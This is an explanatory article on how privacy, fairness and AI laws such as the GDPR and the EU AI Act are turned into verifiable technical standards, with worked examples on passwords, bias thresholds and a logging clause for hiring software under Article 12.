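# Turning legal objectives into technical standards: how privacy and fairness rules become engineering requirements

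## Legal objectives, technical requirements and standards bodies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations that handle personal data to keep it secure. Article 32 (*Security of processing*) calls for "appropriate technical and organisational measures". To decide what is appropriate, an organisation must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of its processing, and the risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives engineers a goal but no clear way to tell when they have met it.

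EN 303 645, a European standard for internet-connected home devices, deals with a small part of the same problem. Its first security clause, in StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1*, a copy of the 2020 edition, says that passwords on devices no longer in their factory state "shall be unique per device or defined by the user". A tester can set up two baby monitors of the same model and see whether one password opens both. A checklist for a four-level product label, held in the Cyber Policy Portal, requires the developer to show that pre-installed passwords differ from device to device and that the device makes the user choose a new one during set-up.

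EN 303 645 is a technical standard, a document in which a standards body sets requirements or guidance for products, services or processes. "Appropriate" is an open-ended legal test, so regulators and courts decide what it means case by case. Privacy and discrimination law contain many such tests, and the EU in particular now relies on standards bodies to turn some of them into requirements that engineers can implement and check.

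### The laws

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that processes information about identifiable people in the EU. It limits what organisations may do with such data, gives people rights over it, and requires organisations to build data protection into their processing from the start (Article 25, "data protection by design"). National authorities enforce it and can impose large fines.

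The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and applies its strictest product requirements to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

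Discrimination law forbids treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It also covers neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, which US lawyers call disparate impact. EU law has a related concept, indirect discrimination. For example, a minimum height for police recruits excludes more women than men, so the police force has to justify it. The AI Act builds on discrimination law, which still determines what counts as prohibited discrimination. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, restates that providers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law.

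### Why lawmakers leave the wording open

One privacy statute has to cover both a village dentist and a national hospital network. A fixed list of security measures would be too demanding for the dentist or too weak for the hospitals, and it would soon be outdated. General wording also lets legislators agree on an aim when they would not agree on a number. The European Commission, the EU's executive, similarly says that the AI Act sets the required results and leaves technical solutions to industry-driven standards and codes of practice so that they can adapt to different uses and new technology.

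The cost falls on whoever has to apply the law. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that without standards every provider of an AI system would have to invent its own proof that the system is good enough. Every assessor would then face evidence in a different form, with little basis for comparing one case with the next. Two companies with identical products could spend money on answering the same question and reach different answers, and two regulators could disagree about both. (Legal economists make a more general case for fixing rules in advance when the same question comes up often.)

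The EU had planned for standards to be ready before the high-risk rules of the AI Act took effect, but they were late. It said that this delay, together with slow preparations by national authorities, had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Legislators then postponed the binding rules, even though the standards are voluntary under the Act. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, describes the purpose in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* as giving companies access to the standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

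### The standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide through national members, normally one per country. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Their joint committee for information technology produces many of their documents on privacy, security and AI. Their procedures have also been converging, and *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) announced one aligned edition of their procedural rules for July 2026.

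Europe has three officially recognised standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC are the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC and also consist of national members. ETSI grew out of telecommunications and admits companies, universities and public agencies directly. A European standard displaces conflicting national ones. For example, ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the current edition of EN 303 645, gives 30 June 2025 as the date for withdrawing any conflicting national standard. ISO's national members, by contrast, are free to ignore its standards.

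The European standards bodies can adopt ISO and IEC documents whole, and the European Commission prefers to build on international work where it fits. But ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different goals and definitions from the quality management system in the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new European standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's research centre, the JRC, says the mismatch arises because existing international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a bank could manage every risk to its own business well and still treat some applicants unfairly.

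IEEE is a professional association of engineers whose best-known standards are those for Wi-Fi. Its committees also write standards on privacy and algorithmic bias, and individual experts can take part without belonging to a national delegation. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) brings together organisations that build and use the web. It publishes its finished standards, which it calls "Recommendations", free of charge.

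The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Commerce Department, as Di Giacomo notes in *Tennessee Privacy Act*. Its staff consult widely, but NIST has no members who vote to approve its texts. Its Privacy Framework and AI Risk Management Framework set out results for an organisation to work towards and leave it to choose the measures.

### Types of document and the meaning of "shall"

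Standards bodies publish several kinds of document, and only some contain requirements that a company can comply with. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (2021), which set the drafting rules for both organisations, define a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. A committee can publish a technical specification instead when the technology is still developing or a standard lacks enough support. A technical specification may contain requirements and may later become a standard. A technical report is purely informative and may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so no company can properly claim to conform to one.

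ETSI has published a European standard, technical specifications and a technical report on connected devices. The standard, EN 303 645, started as a technical specification, and EFFRA's *ETSI EN 303 645* records that national standards organisations commented and voted before it became a European standard. A separate technical specification covers how to assess a device against the standard, and the technical report gives examples of how to implement it.

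In a standards document, the verb shows whether a provision is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement, which the ISO and IEC rules define as objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformity has to meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national statute, and ETSI forbids it except in quotations.

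A "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity. A "should" is weaker, but under EN 303 645 a manufacturer still has to record a justification for every recommendation that it does not follow or considers inapplicable. ETSI also expects later editions to turn some of today's recommendations into requirements.

The rule that requirements must be verifiable excludes much of the language used in legislation. ISO/IEC tell drafters not to write "sufficiently strong", because the phrase is subjective, and "appropriate" would fail for the same reason. Published standards do not always follow this rule. The clause after the password rule in EN 303 645 requires manufacturers to generate pre-installed passwords by a mechanism that "reduces the risk of automated attacks", with no figure for the reduction. ETSI describes its provisions as mainly outcome-focused and expects other standards to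 add fully testable requirements for particular devices.

### Design, performance and process requirements

A design requirement fixes how a thing is built. A performance requirement fixes the result it must reach and leaves the means open. ISO and IEC illustrate the difference with a table: "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a demand that the table stay stable under a stated load is a performance requirement. A process requirement fixes the steps that the maker must follow. Invented clauses for privacy and fairness might look like this:

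| Type | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The camera shall have a physical shutter. | The hiring model shall not use the applicant's sex as an input. |
| Performance | In a specified attack test, the tester shall link no more than 1 in 1,000 records to a named person. | No group's selection rate shall be below 80% of the rate of the most selected group. |
| Process | The maker shall assess privacy risks before each release and record the result. | The provider shall examine the training data for bias and document any correction. |

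Each type has its own weakness. Anyone can check the hiring clause about sex by reading the list of inputs, but a model may infer sex from a first name or a gap in employment. The 80% clause measures the outcome directly, but someone has to choose the figure, and an employer could meet it and still discriminate against an individual applicant. A company could follow both process clauses and still release a poor product.

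ISO and IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible because these leave engineers free to find better solutions. They acknowledge that testing performance can be slow and expensive. Their standards usually leave out the manufacturing process, with exceptions such as pressure vessels, where an inspector may need to see how the maker works.

Standards for AI emphasise process much more. The JRC doubts that a standard can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and wants standards to govern how providers choose, justify and test their own. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so they would leave thresholds to additional standards for each sector. Until those standards exist, a provider may know which steps to take but will still have to decide for itself how good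 the result must be.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

A standard is not legally binding by itself. *Consumer IoT*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), describes EN 303 645 as a standard that manufacturers can implement voluntarily. A standard can gain legal force from outside the document in several ways.

EU product law usually links technical standards to legal requirements through the presumption of conformity. If the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the product must show what is wrong with it. A company may use another method, but must then defend it. The JRC adds that a document containing only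 guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption, which is one reason drafters care about the choice between "shall", which marks a requirement, and "should", which marks a recommendation.

Some US states give companies a statutory defence, which the company has to prove. In Tennessee, a company accused of breaking the state's privacy act can defend itself by showing that it maintains and follows a written privacy policy that "reasonably conforms" to the NIST Privacy Framework or a comparable document (Counsel Stack, *Tenn. Code Ann. § 47-18-3314*, 2026). "Reasonably" is another open-ended legal test, and the lawyers' blog Privacy World considers it uncertain what a company would have to prove. The blog also notes that the scale of the privacy programme depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of the available tools, among other factors. These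 are close to the considerations in Article 32 of the GDPR, so the defence leaves much of the question of what is appropriate unanswered.

A legislature can also repeal such a defence. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to use "reasonable care" when AI helped to make important decisions about consumers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could demonstrate this care through a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI framework. The state replaced the act in 2026. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops both the duty of care and the defences, and leaves algorithmic discrimination to existing discrimination laws.

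Legislators can also make a standard compulsory by referring to it in a law. US rules on accessible technology require federal agencies to follow W3C's web content guidelines on their websites. Parties to a contract can make a standard binding between themselves in the same way. Sometimes legislators copy the substance of a standard into law instead. The United Kingdom's regulations for connected products, for example, require passwords to be either unique or defined by the user.

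Even where no law mentions a standard, a court may treat it as evidence of good practice. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for standards committees, warn that judges could expect a company to have known and followed the relevant content of a standard, including content that is not binding. They advise committees to decide clearly whether each requirement is necessary and to consider leaving out those that are not. Evidence of testing can also help a company. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that a new Connecticut act lets courts count proactive anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment discrimination cases. The same act stops employers from using the involvement of an automated system as a defence.

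## From statute to cited standard in the European Union

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set only essential requirements, which state the result a product must reach or the hazard its maker must address. Standards bodies work out the technical means. A "harmonised standard" is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the European Commission's request. It gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, which the Commission proposed to reform in October 2026, sets out the procedure.

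Legislators developed this system for product safety and extended it to fundamental rights with the AI Act. The first standard under the Act took almost three and a half years to get from request to citation.

### Essential requirements

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the essential requirements. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain those for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, and Article 43 governs conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements.

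In principle, a provider can work from these articles alone if their wording is detailed enough for an assessor to judge conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, notes that the wording of essential requirements supports conformity assessment even without harmonised standards.

### The standardisation request

The Commission then requests the standards. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), explains that the Commission consults stakeholders on a draft request, revises it and obtains the member states' approval. The final standardisation request is a formal decision that lists the documents wanted, sets a deadline and lays down conditions for their content. The standards bodies are private organisations and may refuse the request. Even an accepted request can fail if the deadline is unrealistic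 or the law changes afterwards.

Both problems arose with the AI Act. The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. It named ten topics and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request. It kept the ten topics, brought the conditions into line with the final text of the Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, so it was due only about a week before the standards. They missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

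The 2025 request calls for specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance, with objectively verifiable criteria and test methods "where applicable". It is less demanding on accuracy. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, but need to supply metrics for particular kinds of system only where this is justified. The European Commission also accepted that drafters cannot consider every intended purpose, and asked them to offer at least a range of technical solutions for providers to choose from.

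### Drafting

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI they had set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests also take part. Working groups draft by consensus, which requires that no important group maintains its opposition but does not require unanimity.

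European Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but do not vote or draft. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, that there were seven registered observers. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

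Working groups can fail to agree, or agree on a text that does not match the law. Agreement has been particularly difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS. Outsiders have trouble following these disputes because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents internal. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on this lack of transparency, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

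### Public enquiry and national vote

CEN and CENELEC next open the draft to public enquiry. Any interested organisation can comment, and the national members collect the comments and vote on the draft. They can reject it, or send so many comments that revising it takes months. After the committee revises the text, the national members normally hold a formal vote on the final version. If they approve it, each must adopt the new European standard as a national one.

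The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first of the AI Act standards to reach this stage, on 30 October 2025 according to Longterm Wiki. One of its annexes gives the number prEN 18284 to both the standard on datasets and the one on conformity assessment, an error that an enquiry can catch. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards body, gives the conformity assessment draft as prEN 18285.

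### The attempt to speed up drafting

In mid-October 2025, six weeks after the second missed deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and any draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

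Several committee members objected. According to CMS, they warned that a smaller drafting group and fewer stages could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The boards replied that each draft would still go to its working group for final comments and then to a full public enquiry.

That reply deals with access to the drafts better than with influence over them. By the time a working group sees a text, the small group has made the main choices. Without a formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will also hold the enquiry comments until the next edition, which JTC 21 is to start preparing straight after publication. If an equality organisation found a flaw in the bias standard, the Commission could cite the flawed edition in the meantime, and providers could rely on it. The Commission could also refuse or restrict the citation, but it does not rewrite the text. The critics' warning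 remains a prediction, because the Commission had cited none of the six drafts by late October 2026. Slower drafting would have made providers wait longer for any standard.

### The annex that links clauses to articles

The drafting committee must also state which parts of a standard support which parts of the law. It does this in an annex, usually called Annex ZA, with a table that matches legal provisions to clauses of the standard. The European Commission requires the annex to list any relevant legal requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part. If a clause merely refers to another standard, the committee may not claim that the clause covers what the other standard covers. Where a definition in the standard differs from one in the AI Act, the Act's definition prevails.

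For example, the table in CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft matches the Act's rule on data management procedures, Article 17(1)(f), with clause 8.5. It matches the rule on risk management with clause 8.1, but only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The table marks Article 17(2) "Not covered". That paragraph lets a provider scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, as long as it keeps the necessary rigour and level of protection. A five-person company could therefore follow every clause of the draft and still have no presumption that its scaled-down system was proportionate.

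If a mapping overstates how much of the law a standard covers, the Commission may refuse to cite the standard. Even when the mapping is accurate, readers who skip it can overestimate the standard's coverage, because the title usually suggests wider coverage than the table shows.

### Assessment, citation and later objection

The Commission assesses the finished standard against the law and the request. It hires outside consultants to help with this for many product laws, but for the AI Act it chose its own staff, from the AI Office and its research centre, the JRC. They use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. In the version in ETSI's *Common checklist for ESOs EC HASTAC*, the standards body first confirms that a request covers the document, then marks each criterion as fulfilled or not.

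Several of the European Commission's criteria for assessing standards concern the translation of law into engineering. A standard should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably, it should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This last criterion suits a physical product better than a quality management system, which consists largely of requirements on a company's staff and procedures. Article 17 of the AI Act itself calls for such requirements, so the assessors could hardly apply the criterion literally.

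If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in a decision in the Official Journal. It can also refuse, or exclude part of the standard from the citation. Rejections and further revisions were common in the past, and the Commission says its observers in JTC 21 are there partly to prevent them. The decision to cite matters more because the EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law.

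Under Article 11 of the standardisation regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The presumption of conformity lasts only as long as the reference stays in the Official Journal, so providers have to keep checking it.

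EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, was the first to complete this route for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard was approved on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October by Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's account of the citation mentions no restriction, but a provider should still read the decision and the annex in the final edition before relying on a particular clause.

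### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 supports Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, which the committee could still change before approval, defines "quality" as meeting the legal requirements. This differs from ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations.

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants. Under the draft, its top management has to adopt a quality policy and assign responsibility for the system. The company identifies the legal requirements that apply and chooses how to meet each essential requirement. It may use cited harmonised standards, common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself), other standards or its own solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it has to justify the choice and produce objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

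The company then turns the legal requirements into features that its engineers can build. These "AI system requirements" must be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to verify or validate. The test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The draft does not supply the limits, so the company has to choose and defend its own. For example, it might set a maximum difference in error rates between men and women.

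The duties continue after the product goes on sale. The company must control changes to the software, check its suppliers, monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. Breaching legal duties that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so the company could have to report unlawful discrimination against applicants.

The draft recommends consulting the people affected but does not require it. One example calls consulting workers about a recruitment system "essential", but the clause it illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consultation.

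A company that follows EN 18286 can benefit from a presumption that it has the procedures Article 17 of the AI Act requires. It must still show separately that its data, accuracy and human oversight meet Articles 10, 15 and 14. This legal effect is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), an article on the role of the European consumer organisation ANEC, says consumers will get stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Many of those safeguards, particularly for fairness, depend on standards that are still drafts.

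### The remaining drafts and the new dates

The table shows the main documents for each of the ten topics in the request, mostly as Portail Qualité listed them in July 2026. By 21 October, EN 18286 was still the only document the Commission had cited, and the European Parliament described the rest as under development.

| Topic | Main documents | AI Act article |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
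| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | 10 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | 12 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Test methods in prEN 18281 (computer vision) and ISO/IEC 23282 (language) | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 |

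The plan was still changing in 2026. In October 2025 prEN 18229 had two parts, one for logging, transparency and human oversight and one for accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the list had separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, and no part for accuracy and robustness. The drafts also depend on one another. For example, the dataset standard refers to the bias standard for the Act's duties to examine data for bias and correct it, so a delay to the bias standard affects both.

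Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed two groups of rules in the AI Act. The rules for the sensitive uses listed in the Act were moved from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU laws regulate from 2 August 2027 to August 2028. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the Parliament settled its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first group of rules would have taken effect.

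The European Union made the change partly because standards were missing and national authorities were slow to prepare. The same regulation allows more companies and public bodies to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

The Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, which give providers more certainty about when their duties begin but less about what support they will have by then. If the remaining standards are late again, the rules will apply without them. The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first of the new dates, so the Commission would have to extend or replace it if the work were unfinished.

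By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which, like harmonised standards, also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission must first have requested harmonised standards, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time.

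Providers are under more pressure to follow common specifications than harmonised standards, because a provider that departs from the specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Common specifications are also meant to be temporary. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

The main argument for common specifications is that companies need something to follow. Kommerskollegium notes that companies without a harmonised standard often have to pay for an outside assessment. Under the AI Act this matters most for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The Commission could also use a common specification to settle a point on which a committee of competing interests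 had failed to agree for years.

Kommerskollegium nevertheless wants common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases. It finds it unclear who would draft them, whether outsiders would have a real say, and how they would relate to international standards. Borrowing text from ISO or IEC could also lead to copyright disputes. The board was also responding to the growing use of common specifications in EU law. It counted ten product laws that already provided for them and a proposal to add them to sixteen more, without an explicit rule that harmonised standards must come first. That last objection applies less to the AI Act, which requires the Commission to request harmonised standards first and to consult an advisory forum of stakeholders. Neither safeguard requires the Commission to seek the consensus that a standards committee needs.

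Two deadlines had been missed, so the Commission had a strong case that the condition about delay was met. But under a recital of the AI Act, in the unofficial copy by Springlex (2024), the Commission should take account of technical complexity before it responds to a delay by adopting common specifications. In its own request of June 2025, it had described the subject as technically complex and novel. The Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

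## Turning a legal sentence into clauses and tests

Whoever writes the requirements, whether a standards committee, the Commission or a single company, has to turn a sentence of law into something an engineer can build and a tester can check. Drafters split the sentence into its parts, define the terms and choose among a design, performance or process requirement. They then write the clause and set an acceptance criterion, which is the condition a product must satisfy to meet the requirement. They also specify the evidence a tester needs and record which part of the law the clause supports.

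The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs is a useful example because it already looks almost technical. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") monitor its operation.

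A rejected job applicant may complain a year later that the employer's ranking software treated her unfairly. Without a log, the employer may be unable to tell which version of the software scored her application or whether a recruiter changed the score.

### Splitting the sentence

| Part | In Article 12 | What the drafter still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | None; the subject of the sentence is the system | Who has to build and test the logging |
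| Trigger | The system is high-risk | When recording starts and stops |
| Duty | Allow automatic recording | Whether a user may switch it off |
| Object | Events relevant to the three purposes | Which events those are |
| Qualifier | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" | How much detail to record |

Other articles fill some of the gaps. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance, so the provider is the missing actor. Article 12 requires only that the system be able to record events, so a drafter who worked from it alone could specify a system that deletes its logs every night. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

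In *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (2008), Travis Breaux and Annie Antón developed a systematic way to do this and applied it to the US privacy rule for health data. Their method goes through a regulation statement by statement and records who may or must do what with which data. It also follows cross-references and sets priorities between rules, so that engineers do not implement a general permission to disclose data while overlooking an exception that forbids it.

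### Defining the terms

"Event" could mean a keystroke or a completed hiring round. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European logging standard (prEN 18229-1), defines it as a change of state or of a particular set of circumstances. A note adds that an expected change that does not occur also counts. So if a recruiter should have reviewed a low score and did not, the omission can be an event.

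The same draft explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. This is much easier to test than "traceability" alone, although deciding what is "sufficient" still requires judgement.

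Drafters cannot always borrow a definition from an international standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, includes entries that users write manually in an AI system's logs, but Article 12 requires automatic recording. A hiring system that relied on recruiters to type a note after each decision could therefore meet the international definition and still break the law.

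### An experiment with speed limits

Undefined terms cause trouble even when a law sets a numerical limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 computer science students at the US military academy at West Point to write programs to enforce speed limits. Each student worked alone for two weeks with the same data on a car's speed during an hour-long commute and the limits along the route.

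The researchers gave three groups different instructions. One group had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent, a distinction explained in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The third received a written specification and a spoken briefing on it. A lawyer and a computer scientist had checked the specification for accuracy.

The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an article on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. The number depended heavily on what counted as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends two minutes above the limit, a program could issue one ticket or 120. Programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the limit. On hilly stretches, the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to it.

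Many of the programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would, as Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports. The researchers recommended a software specification and rigorous testing to guard against such variation.

A shared specification settles the question once instead of 52 times, but the answer can still be wrong. If the specification counted every reading as an offence, all 52 programs would have the same fault. The experiment probably exaggerates how much programs would vary in a company, where programmers can talk to each other and ask a lawyer.

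Access to a lawyer does not reliably solve the problem, though. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied teams that built legal software, some of which included legal experts. The tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh, and the participants did not notice. The researchers attributed the failures to breakdowns in communication between the disciplines. That is a reason to test software against cases a lawyer has worked out separately, as well as having a lawyer on the team.

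Readers can disagree about the meaning of many passages in a legal text. For *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Aaron Massey and colleagues gave 17 technologists and policy analysts a guide to types of ambiguity and asked them to find examples in 104 lines of legal text. In 50 minutes, the participants found about 33 ambiguities on average. The average shows how common ambiguities are, but two participants with the same count may have marked different words.

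Agreement between engineers can improve with practice. *ICAIL 2021*, a blog's summary of a conference on AI and law, describes an experiment in which three engineers encoded legislation as formal rules. The similarity of their rules rose from 16% in the first week to 38% in the second. The exact figures mean little, since only three people took part and there is no standard measure of similarity, but most of the rules still differed in the second week.

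### Writing the clause and the test

For the hiring software, a design requirement could list the fields in each log record. A performance requirement could demand that an assessor be able to reconstruct a decision from the log, and a process requirement could tell the provider how to choose the events. The following clause is an invented illustration, not text from any standard. It combines a design requirement with a test of the result:

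> Whenever the system scores an application, a recruiter overrides a score or the provider installs an update, the system shall automatically write one log record with the fields listed below. The system shall not display a score until it has stored the record.

| Field | Content | Events |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | Consecutive number | All |
| `time` | Date and time in UTC, to the second | All |
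| `event` | Score, override or update | All |
| `version` | Version of the software and model in use after the event | All |
| `application_ref` | Code that points to the stored application | Score, override |
| `result` | The score, or the old and new scores | Score, override |
| `user_ref` | Code that identifies the recruiter | Override |

The clause settles the question that divided the programmers in the speeding experiment: a system that scores 50 applications in one run must write 50 records. Numbering the records consecutively makes a deleted one easier to spot. The log points to each application instead of copying it, so it doesn't hold a second set of CVs.

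A tester checks the clause by running a script on a copy of the product. The script scores 150 applications, overrides 40 of the scores and installs 10 updates. The tester keeps a separate list of these 200 events, timed by another clock, and compares it with the exported log. The tester then disconnects the log storage and submits one more application.

The product passes if the log contains exactly one record for each of the 200 events and no others, every field matches the tester's list, every recorded time is correct to within one second, and the system displays no score while the storage is disconnected. Otherwise it fails. The evidence is the script, the tester's list, the exported log, the product's version number and the result of the comparison. A second tester could repeat the test and should reach the same verdict.

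The figures are choices that depend on how the system is used. Precision to one second is enough for a hiring decision but too coarse for an automated braking system. Withholding scores when the storage fails protects the record but interrupts the service, which an employer may accept and a hospital's emergency department may not.

The product could also pass the test and still fail to record something important. Suppose the software cannot read scanned CVs and silently drops them. The clause requires no record of these applications because they are never scored, so the log looks complete. The drafter can add "rejected as unreadable" to the list of events, but only after someone has thought of it. A process requirement to review the list against the risk assessment and users' complaints would help, although no script can test whether the review was any good.

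### Recording the link back to the law

The last step is a table that shows which part of the law each requirement supports and what remains uncovered. For the illustrative clause it might look like this:

| Part of Article 12 | Support from the clause | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12(1), automatic recording over the lifetime | The three kinds of event and the scripted test | The test covers one version at one time |
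| 12(2)(a), risks and substantial modifications | Versions, scores and overrides | Applications that the system never scores |
| 12(2)(b), monitoring after sale | All fields | The provider may have no access to a customer's log |
| 12(2)(c), monitoring by the deployer | Scores and overrides | The employer needs a way to read the log |
| 12(3), remote biometric identification | None | Does not apply to this product |

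This is a company's version of the Annex ZA table in a harmonised standard. If legislators amend Article 12, the company can use the table to find the clauses it has to revise. If an engineer wants to remove a field to save storage, the table shows which legal duty depends on that field.

### The Joint Research Centre's criteria

The JRC set out in 2024 what it expected of standards for the AI Act. Its criteria work well as a check on a single clause:

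- The clause addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
- It concerns the AI system itself and covers its whole life, from the first idea to updates after sale.
- It gives explicit criteria both for the provider who implements it and for the person who assesses compliance.
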